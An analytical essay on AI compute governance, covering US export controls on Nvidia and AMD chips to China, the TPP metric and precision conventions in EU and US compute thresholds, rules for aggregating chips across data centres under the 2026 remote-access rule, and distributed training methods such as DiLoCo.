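Training speed is usually limited by arithmetic, and a buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. IFP put a pending order at over $16 billion for 1.3 million chips, or about $12,300 per H20. At that price, enough H20s to match one H100 cost about $82,000, well above the usual price of an H100.

### Compliance or circumvention?

All three Chinese versions fell outside 3A090 when Nvidia introduced them. Governments publish numerical limits partly so that companies know what they may sell, and Nvidia said the A800 met a clear test. If officials had wanted to limit something else, they could have written that into the rule. Nvidia's shareholders would also have had reason to complain if it had given up a large legal market to respect an unwritten limit.

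Officials judged redesigned chips by the purpose of the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2023 changes were meant to prevent "technical workarounds" and that the 2022 limits had let through chips that were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that let Chinese customers do AI, she would put export controls on that chip the next day.

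The H800 is the clearer case of gaming by the definition used here. It kept all of the H100's speed for AI work, skilled engineers could partly make up for what it lost, and it existed only because of the rule. The H20 is harder to judge. The bureau wrote the 2023 bands to control chips for AI training, and the H20 was 85% slower than the H100 as a training chip, so the rule worked by that standard. But IFP points out that running models has since become part of building them. Developers run models to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Newer models also reason at length before they answer. The H20 was still good at running models, which had become valuable and which the 2023 rule did not measure.

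### 2025: a licence requirement by letter

By early 2025 about a million H20s were in China, and IFP reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more. IFP urged the bureau to stop the shipments, arguing that the buyers would probably use the chips in clusters large enough to fall under a separate limit on supercomputers.

The government did so in April, without changing the published bands. It told Nvidia in a letter that the H20 needed a licence because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter therefore brought interconnect back into the test 18 months after the bureau had dropped it, and added memory bandwidth for the first time.

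A letter is quick, and designers can't prepare for it by building to a published number. But other firms can't work out their own obligations from it. IFP wanted the bureau to follow up with a general rule and offered two versions. The first would control any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a kind that already needs a licence when sold separately, and would reuse existing definitions. The second would add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density, so officials could adjust the limit as technology changed.

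The H20 ban lasted three months. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025), the administration quietly reversed it by assuring Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The chip still needed a licence, however, and by December the US government had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). By then Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, apparently to help domestic chip makers.

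### January 2026: a higher line for licences

The next step concerned Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip. It has the same processor die as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,824, but it has more and faster memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. IFP describes the H200 as almost ten times over the TPP threshold, which is true for the lowest threshold in the bands, 1,600 TPP, but it is 3.3 times over the 4,800 TPP threshold.

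The bureau left those bands in place, so an H200 still needs a licence. But under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials no longer presume that they should refuse an export to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They decide case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. They still presume refusal for shipments from other countries to China, and for shipments to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

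The rule gives two examples of chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is about a quarter below both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X does 1,307 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is less than half a per cent below the limit. The chip had already been on sale for about a year, and AMD did not have to reduce its performance to fit. The government seems to have set the limit just above it, much as it based the 2002 limit for supercomputers on a popular server.

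Memory bandwidth became a published measure in a rule that loosened the controls. IFP had proposed it as a reason to require a licence, but the rule sets a maximum bandwidth for chips to get the more lenient review. The bands in 3A090 still don't mention memory bandwidth.

The 2026 rule counts only DRAM, the main memory that sits on separate chips, which avoids the bureau's 2006 problem of choosing among layers of memory. It counts DRAM both inside and outside the processor's package. If a processor reaches some of its memory over a network link, the exporter must count that traffic as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so it can't be left out of both. Memory on the processor die isn't DRAM, so a chip that kept a model's parameters there could run the model very fast and still have a low memory bandwidth under the rule. But such memory takes up a lot of silicon, so the chip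 would hold only a small part of a large model. The rule doesn't limit interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter has to report it.

An independent US laboratory must also check samples from each shipment against the figures in the application. Under the earlier rules, the manufacturer's own brochure was sufficient evidence.

### The volume cap

The rule also limits quantity. The exporter must show that the chips going to China and Macau will amount to no more than half of the quantity of the same product that US customers have received for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial US shipment to the application date, so the limit rises as US customers receive more chips.

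In the Federal Register text, the introduction compares amounts of product shipped, while the binding text compares aggregate TPP. The two measures agree for a single chip with a single rating. If US customers have received a million H200s, with a total of 15.8 billion TPP, then 500,000 H200s, with 7.9 billion TPP, may go to China. The measures could differ only if exporters were allowed to pool products with different ratings, and the words "same advanced computing commodities" suggest that they aren't.

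This cap makes it much harder to repeat what Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its cap, set at half of US sales, would be zero. Selling a slower variant under an old name would not get around the cap, because the rule identifies a product partly by its TPP and bandwidth, and the exporter must explain any change in them since launch. The bureau's summary adds that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. These conditions do not apply to a chip that stays below all the 3A090 bands, because it does not need a licence.

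How much the cap holds back depends on American demand. IFP estimated in December 2025 that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. With unlimited H200 exports, the ratio would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2, depending on Chinese demand and on how far developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. IFP opposed the exports, and its wide range shows how uncertain such forecasts are. But its reasoning about single chips is hard to fault. Buyers can link weaker chips into clusters, so performance per dollar and the number of chips they can buy matter most. IFP estimated that a Chinese lab with H200s could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money. A limit on the number of chips can prevent that, unlike a limit on each chip's TPP.

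### What has changed since January

The limits for a single chip have been fairly stable. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised 3A090 early in 2025, in connection with a presumption about which chips foundries should treat as controlled. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing power, lists four main changes in its summary: to data centres that serve Chinese companies, licences for five more countries, the foundry presumption, and the repeal of an unenforced Biden-era rule. None of them changes the TPP and density bands or the January policy on H200s.

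Few of the chips reached China at first. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first Beijing-approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

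Licensing records that a congressional committee released on 19 November show a much higher total. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and that the bureau had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have as much processing power as 5.9 million H20s. It was unclear from the records how many had arrived.

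## Does a low-precision operation count as much as a high-precision one?

TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, while the EU guidelines weight them equally. The difference mattered little when nearly everyone trained at 16 bits. But developers now train large models at 8 bits and even at 4, so the choice of convention can change a count by a factor of two or more.

### Why developers use fewer bits

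A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. A format with fewer bits has fewer possible values, and the chip has to round to one of them. The usual 16-bit format for AI rounds 2.4 to 2.406, an error of about 0.3%. A common 8-bit format rounds it to 2.5, an error of about 4%. In the 4-bit format on Nvidia's recent chips, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so 2.4 becomes 2, an error of 17%.

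Developers accept these errors because low-precision arithmetic is fast. A multiplier for short numbers uses less silicon, and short numbers take less time to fetch from memory. Each halving of the bits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second, according to an estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The study also reports that a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. A neural network adds up thousands of products at a time, and many of the rounding errors cancel out in the sum.

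Training needs more precision than answering questions, because it consists of many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding can wipe out. Developers therefore keep a more precise master copy of the parameters and use low precision only for the big multiplications, which make up most of the computation. At 4 bits they also need scale factors. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares a multiplier that scales the possible values to fit that block.

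### Training results at 8 and 4 bits

DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly at 8 bits. Before the full run, its engineers trained two smaller models at both 8 and 16 bits and compared the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. Nvidia did the same for 4 bits in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

| Test | Parameters | Training tokens | Comparison | Extra loss |
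|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, smaller model | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | 8 bits against 16 | Below 0.25% |
| DeepSeek, larger model | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | 8 bits against 16 | Below 0.25% |
| Nvidia, smaller model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4 bits against 16 | About 1.5% |
| Nvidia, larger model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 4 bits against 8 | Below 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |

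The gap is close to zero at 8 bits. It is wider at 4 bits, but it had little effect on what Nvidia's larger model could do. The 4-bit version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit version scored 62.62%. Nvidia had to leave about 16% of the model's main layers at 16 bits to keep training stable.

In 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, which it trained in the 4-bit format on 25 trillion tokens. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the EU threshold and well beyond the scale of a laboratory test.

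### What the rules count

The regimes differ on bit length, and also on whole-number (integer) arithmetic and on sparsity:

| Rule | Unit | Bit length | Integer operations | Sparse speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Operations per second × bits | Weighted | Count like floating-point ones | Excluded |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Total floating-point operations | Ignored | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
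| US reporting proposal, training runs | Total operations | Not mentioned | Count | Not mentioned |
| US reporting proposal, clusters | Operations per second | Not mentioned | Count | Excluded |
| California and New York laws | Total operations | Not mentioned | Count | Not mentioned |

The technical notes for the chip controls (Federal Register, 2024) give an integer operation the same weight as a floating-point operation of the same bit length. A copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still refers licence applicants to those notes and requires them to state the total processing performance (TPP) of each item they want to ship.

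The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision". The usual estimate from a model's size and its training data doesn't depend on precision either.

The US never finalized its reporting rule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from anyone conducting a training run of more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. That month the bureau also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule that included a control on model weights trained with 10^26 or more "operations". According to the National Law Review, that term included mathematical operations in both pre-training and later training. The bureau said in May 2025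 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power formally repealed it.

The states adopted the same number and part of the wording. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't mention bit length. New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Read plainly, both laws count every operation equally, whatever its precision. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and could recommend a more exact one. Its review must consider how easily an outsider could verify whether a model is covered.

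### The 1,000 chips at 8 bits

The 1,000 H100s from the first section do 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. At 8 bits the peak speed of each chip is 1,979 trillion operations a second instead of 989 trillion, so at the same utilisation the cluster does twice the work:

1,000 × 8,640,000 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

It would cross the EU line after 146 days instead of 293. Its TPP stays at about 15.8 million, because 1,979 × 8 and 989 × 16 are equal apart from rounding.

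TPP is therefore the more lenient convention for a developer who works at low precision, who gets nearly twice as much useful training from a fixed TPP allowance as one who stays at 16 bits. Under the EU convention, switching to 8 bits doesn't lower the count for a given model and dataset. It makes the run faster and cheaper, so the developer reaches the threshold sooner. A developer right at the EU threshold would have a slight reason to go back to 16 bits, because the model would learn a little more from each counted operation. But few would do so, because it would take about twice the chip time to reduce the loss by perhaps a quarter of one per cent.

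### Which peak speed goes into the estimate?

The doubling above assumes that chips reach the same utilisation at 8 bits as at 16, and real runs can fall well short of that. Training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, that averages 327 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak. Doing multiplications at 8 bits didn't speed up the parts of the job that ran at higher precision or the communication between chips.

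In the Commission's formula for hardware-based estimates, peak speed times utilisation should give the speed the chips achieved. Any peak works if the developer measures utilisation against that same peak. The estimate becomes unreliable when the developer takes one of the peaks on the datasheet and assumes a utilisation from a rule of thumb. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the V3 run comes out at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 7.9 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 when estimated from the size of the model.

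The Commission asks only for the chips' "peak theoretical performance" and doesn't name a precision. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the format used in training. If several formats run on the same chips, they recommend the peak for the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total. For V3, it would overestimate the total by a factor of 2.4 unless DeepSeek also used its measured utilisation.

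The opposite error is more useful to a developer near the threshold. If the 1,000-chip cluster really achieves 40% of its 8-bit peak, a developer who enters the 16-bit peak and the same 40% will report half the true figure. The Commission's 30% error margin doesn't cover a mistake of that size, but an outsider who saw only the chip count, the dates and a plausible utilisation could not detect it.

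Sparsity adds another factor of two to the advertised speed. If two parameters in every group of four are zero, Nvidia's chips can skip them and finish in half the time. The advertised sparse speed counts the skipped multiplications as though the chip had done them. Anyone who copied the H100's largest 8-bit figure, 3,958 trillion operations per second, into the formula at 40% utilization would get 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the 100-day run, which is over the EU threshold.

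The Commission's worked example for an H100 uses 989 trillion operations per second, the dense 16-bit figure, so it evidently didn't intend developers to use sparse speeds for ordinary runs. For runs that do use sparsity, Erben and colleagues want developers to count only operations on non-zero parameters, and to use the matching peak speed in hardware-based estimates. If the matching speed is the advertised sparse peak, the two instructions conflict, because the hardware-based estimate would include the operations on zeros that the other method leaves out.

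The US reporting proposal set its threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity", according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development*. That wording excludes sparsity but doesn't specify a precision. About 101,000 H100s would reach the threshold at 16 bits, but 51,000 would do so at 8. The range is wider on newer chips. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra, the design used in the B300, at 2,500 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4, so reaching the threshold would take 40,000 of these chips at 16 bits and fewer than 7,000 at 4. An owner who trained at 16 bits could have argued that the 4-bit speed wasn't "for AI training", at least until results like Nvidia's came out.

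### Integers and operations that fit no category

The AI Act's threshold is in floating-point operations, so, read literally, it would give a model trained entirely with 8-bit integers a count of zero. The Commission's instruction to count "all operations" suggests that integer operations count too, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. I doubt that anyone will train a large model this way just to claim a count of zero, since integers are poorly suited to the wide range of sizes that numbers take during training. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its count is below the threshold. The American wording avoids the problem by covering both integer and floating-point operations.

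Some model designs need very little multiplication. In BitNet, a research design from 2023, most parameters are either +1 or −1, so multiplying a number by such a parameter only keeps or flips its sign, and the chip mainly adds. Erben and colleagues suggest that the estimate for such models could fall from 6 operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula, the count would then be 1.0 × 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold.

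The 0.16 figure is not a valid operation count because it is derived from energy use. A multiplication and an addition take 7.66 picojoules at 16 bits and 0.20 in BitNet, and dividing 6 by the ratio of the two gives 0.16. An addition that uses little energy is still an operation, and the same study recommends counting all operations equally. Even counting only the additions would lower the figure from 6 to about 3. Moreover, the energy saving applies to running the model. BitNet's training still uses higher-precision numbers for the adjustments, which account for about two-thirds of the work. Still, a developer who wanted a low estimate could now cite a study published by the Commission's own research centre.

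New York's original bill counted "computational operations", but legislators replaced that term with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original term would have covered designs like this. Under California's definition, adding small whole numbers is clearly an integer operation. It is less clear whether "integer operation" includes comparing two strings of single bits, or a calculation that a chip carries out with electrical currents instead of digits. The US chip controls have a similar ambiguity, since TPP counts multiply-accumulate steps. A designer could argue that a circuit which only flips signs and adds doesn't multiply, though a regulator could answer that multiplying by −1 is still multiplication.

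### Does bit length track usefulness?

The Nvidia paper allows a rough estimate. Its 8-billion-parameter model had about 1.5% extra loss in NVFP4 and about 2.5% in a rival 4-bit format, which needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4. Closing a gap of one percentage point therefore took about 36% more training. At that rate, making up for the extra loss takes at most 8% more operations at 8 bits and about 59% more at 4 bits. An 8-bit operation is then worth at least 0.93 of a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation about 0.63.

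| Bits | Estimated usefulness | Weight in TPP | Weight in the EU count | Weight on the 1991 CTP scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

These estimates apply a conversion rate from one company's models to another's, so the second decimal place means little. They are probably too low, because extra tokens are an inefficient way to improve a small model already trained on a trillion of them. Either way, equal counting is nearly right at 8 bits and somewhat too high at 4, while TPP is too low by about half at 8 bits and by more at 4. The old CTP scale comes closest of the three, even though officials dropped it partly because it gave too much credit to low-precision operations. They were thinking of weapons calculations, which need 64 bits.

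Lowering precision must stop helping at some point. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to 465 small training runs, counting each operation in proportion to its bit length, as TPP does. For a fixed amount of compute on that measure, the best models came from training at 7 or 8 bits. If an operation's usefulness were proportional to its bit length, every precision would have done equally well. They also found that below 4 bits, a model would have to grow disproportionately to make up for the lost accuracy. They used simpler rounding methods than Nvidia's, so the best precision may be lower by now.

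Under a TPP limit, designers can add faster low-precision arithmetic with little effect on a chip's TPP. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, from 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 296 trillion at 8. A successor that also did 592 trillion at 4 bits would have the same TPP, but could do about a third more useful training, or twice the arithmetic when answering questions. TPP rises only if speed increases by a larger factor than the number of bits falls. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is 60,000 rather than 40,000, because TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. A limit on plain operations per second would instead encourage designers to leave out 4-bit modes.

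Still, it makes sense to keep bit length in a hardware measure, because an exporter can't know what precision the buyer will use. A limit of 300 trillion operations a second, regardless of bit length, would be strict for an 8-bit chip and loose for a 64-bit one. Multiplying by bit length gives most chips a single rating that doesn't depend on how they are used. But TPP understates how far ahead the newest chips are. By TPP, Blackwell Ultra is 3.8 times as powerful as an H200. With the estimated weights above, and each chip at its fastest precision, the ratio is about 5.

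## When are separate chips and data centres added together?

A limit on each chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer may connect. GAO found that by 2000 buyers could build powerful clusters from ordinary computers that needed no licence. A rule aimed at large AI systems therefore needs an aggregation rule, which sets when chips in different racks, buildings or companies are added together.

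Drafters can add chips up in five obvious ways: by building, fast network, owner, customer or country. People who want a low count can get around each of them. An owner can lower a building's total by putting up a second building, or a network's total by slowing down one link. Owners can lower their own totals by setting up a separate company or renting instead of buying, and customers can lower theirs by renting under several names. Buyers can get around a country's total by ordering through a neighbouring country, although no single firm can split that total.

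Three US rules have combined these methods differently:

| Rule | Which chips it adds together | Line | Line in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Those in one data centre with fast links | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 at 16 bits |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Those in one country, apart from small orders and approved companies | 790 million TPP | About 50,000 |
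| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Those serving restricted customers at one data centre or several linked ones | 12 million TPP | About 758 |

### By building and link: the 2023 executive order

President Biden's order required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a group of machines counted as a large cluster if they were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by links of over 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), and had a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second for AI training. "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

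A purpose-built AI cluster would easily have met the link condition, because an H100 server typically has eight network ports of 400 Gbit/s each. The building condition was easier to avoid. An owner with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have had 5.9 × 10^19 operations a second at each site and would not have had to report either, however fast the connection between them.

BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) left out the single-building condition but raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s. The two data centres would have counted as one cluster if the owner had joined them with a fast enough connection. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

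### By country and company: the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that same month, put countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and most of the rest got a quota. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set the quota at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. Chips counted toward the quota whichever building or network they were in, so 500 clusters of 100 H100s used up as much of it as one cluster of 50,000.

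But a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of the country's quota. Thirty buyers at that limit would have had 51,000 H100s, more than the whole quota. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump administration officials were considering cutting the exemption to about 500 H100s.

Approved companies also had their own allocations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. Chips that ABC gets under a licence before approval count against the host country's allocation, while those it gets after approval count against ABC's own allocation there. The White House put such an allocation at up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the quota for all unapproved buyers in the country combined.

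Cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a worldwide approval. An approved company could keep at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. Because these limits were shares of the company's total, it could increase the amount it was allowed in Malaysia by building more in Texas.

The government never enforced the rule, so it is unclear how many buyers would have split their orders to fit the exemption.

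### By customer: the remote-access rule

Under both earlier rules, a chip's location mattered more than who was using it remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. As a result, a Chinese company could rent thousands of H100s without a licence, even though it needed one to buy a single H100 abroad.

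The November 2026 rule narrows that opinion by regulating the hardware used for the rental. The 12-million threshold applies to the TPP that a supplier knows a data centre will provide to restricted customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will review applications case by case.

The threshold is low, equal to 200 of the newer B300s, which have 60,000 TPP each. Nvidia sells chips of that generation in racks of 72, so an operator could give restricted customers two full racks without a licence but not three.

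The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. A tenant who trained a language model and called it a recommender would violate the requirement. But a Chinese company could lawfully move its real recommendation work to rented chips abroad, then use the chips this frees up at home for training.

### 700 chips at each of three sites

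Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of three sites. That gives it 11.1 million TPP at each site, below the threshold, and 33.2 million in total, well above it. Whether the suppliers need a licence depends first on whether the sites are "linked data centers", which, as Morrison Foerster notes, replicate data, share resources and balance workloads.

It also depends on which customers go into the total. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". The line could therefore apply to each company separately, to each corporate group, or to all the restricted customers of a data centre together. These are the highest totals that would count under each reading, in millions of TPP:

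| Arrangement | Each company separately | Each corporate group | All restricted customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company at three unlinked sites | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| One company at three linked sites | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Three sister companies, one at each of three unlinked sites | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Three sister companies, one at each of three linked sites | 11.1 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies at one site | 11.1 | 11.1 | 33.2 |

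The last reading seems the most natural, because the rule sets its threshold in "aggregate" TPP and is meant to limit what a data centre supplies. Under that reading, a customer would also gain nothing by renting through affiliates at the same site. The first reading would let a company multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

None of the readings covers a customer whose chips are at unlinked sites. The customer in the example would have 2,100 H100s, slightly more than the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even one site's 700 chips could supply V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in 166 days.

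Operators will therefore care a lot about the meaning of "linked". Even if three unrelated operators have no network of their own connecting their sites, the customer can run software that sends results between those sites over the internet. It is unclear whether that would link the data centres or only the customer's programs. A lawyer could also argue that sites count as linked only if they do all three things in the definition, so two sites that exchange data but never balance workloads would stay separate.

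Answering users' questions needs even less communication between sites, because each site can run its own copy of the model and serve its own region. A customer who splits this work into blocks of 700 chips therefore loses very little.

### Parent companies and changes of use

The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese company from escaping the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It is stricter than the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist. In September 2025 BIS extended those restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

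The test gives a clear answer for a wholly owned subsidiary but not for every company with Chinese investors. A Singapore firm with three Chinese shareholders holding 30% each, for example, may have no ultimate parent. The bureau expects suppliers to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country, though the licence requirement depends on headquarters. A start-up whose founders really moved it and its holding company out of China could also drop out of the count while keeping the same engineers and users.

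The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. In US export law, a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country counts as a transfer, even if the item stays in its rack. If an operator that rents 700 H100s to one Chinese customer rents that customer 100 more, it crosses the threshold and needs a licence. The same could happen if the operator connects two separate sites, without moving or buying any chips. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies to anyone who holds the chips, including people who had no part in the original sale.

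Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". They can also cut their restricted customers back to 758 H100s.

The rule regulates exports and later transfers abroad, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

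### Early reactions and effects

Morrison Foerster told clients that parts of the rule were unexpected, and singled out the threshold and the aggregation method as subjects for public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen that before.

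Within two weeks, according to reports relayed by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

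Much of this evidence is second-hand, and only part of it concerns the 12-million line. The same rule also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which exempted US-headquartered companies that file reports. That requirement probably explains most of the halted shipments. Operators' attempts to get rid of chips they had bought for Chinese tenants are better evidence that the remote-access limit had an effect.

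SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move their training home and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would make sense, because a company can easily divide the work of running models among unlinked sites. But SemiAnalysis also infers from trade statistics and its own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If so, smuggling may matter more than any ambiguity about linked sites.

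### How distant sites train one model

Splitting a training run helps a developer only if the separate sites can work on the same model. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The sites then average their adjustments to the model and continue from the same point.

Data centres that average their changes after every training step learn just as a single cluster would, but they need a fast connection. In DiLoCo, a method published by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, each site trains alone for about 500 steps before the sites average their changes, which cuts the traffic between them about 500-fold.

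The table shows this calculation for two pairs of sites. The assumptions are 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, 16 million tokens per step, two bytes sent per parameter, and a transfer spread evenly over the time available.

| | Two sites of 700 H100s | Two sites of 60,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Time per step | 12 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
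| Data each site sends | 140 gigabytes | 800 gigabytes |
| Link needed, averaging every step | 92 Gbit/s | 7,900 Gbit/s |
| Link needed, averaging every 500 steps | 0.2 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s |

With DiLoCo, the small pair could train over a good office internet connection. The large pair would need 16 Gbit/s, far below the thresholds of 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 order and 300 Gbit/s in the later proposal. A link-speed test would have counted each pair as two separate clusters, even though the two were training one model.

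Large companies can pay for the faster connection. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several data centres, averaging at every step over its own network. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. Smaller customers can now buy a similar service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to the customer as one cluster. These two data centres would surely count as linked under the November rule.

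Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used as many as 14 servers at a time, spread across three continents, and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A March 2026 report on Covenant-72B describes training 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 used, but about a hundredth of Gemini Ultra's.

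Spreading chips across distant sites makes them somewhat less efficient because they wait while the sites exchange data. Prime Intellect reported that its chips were computing 96% of the time when all the servers were in the United States and 83% when they were on three continents. Utilisation was about 43% without any exchange, 41% within the United States and 36% across three continents.

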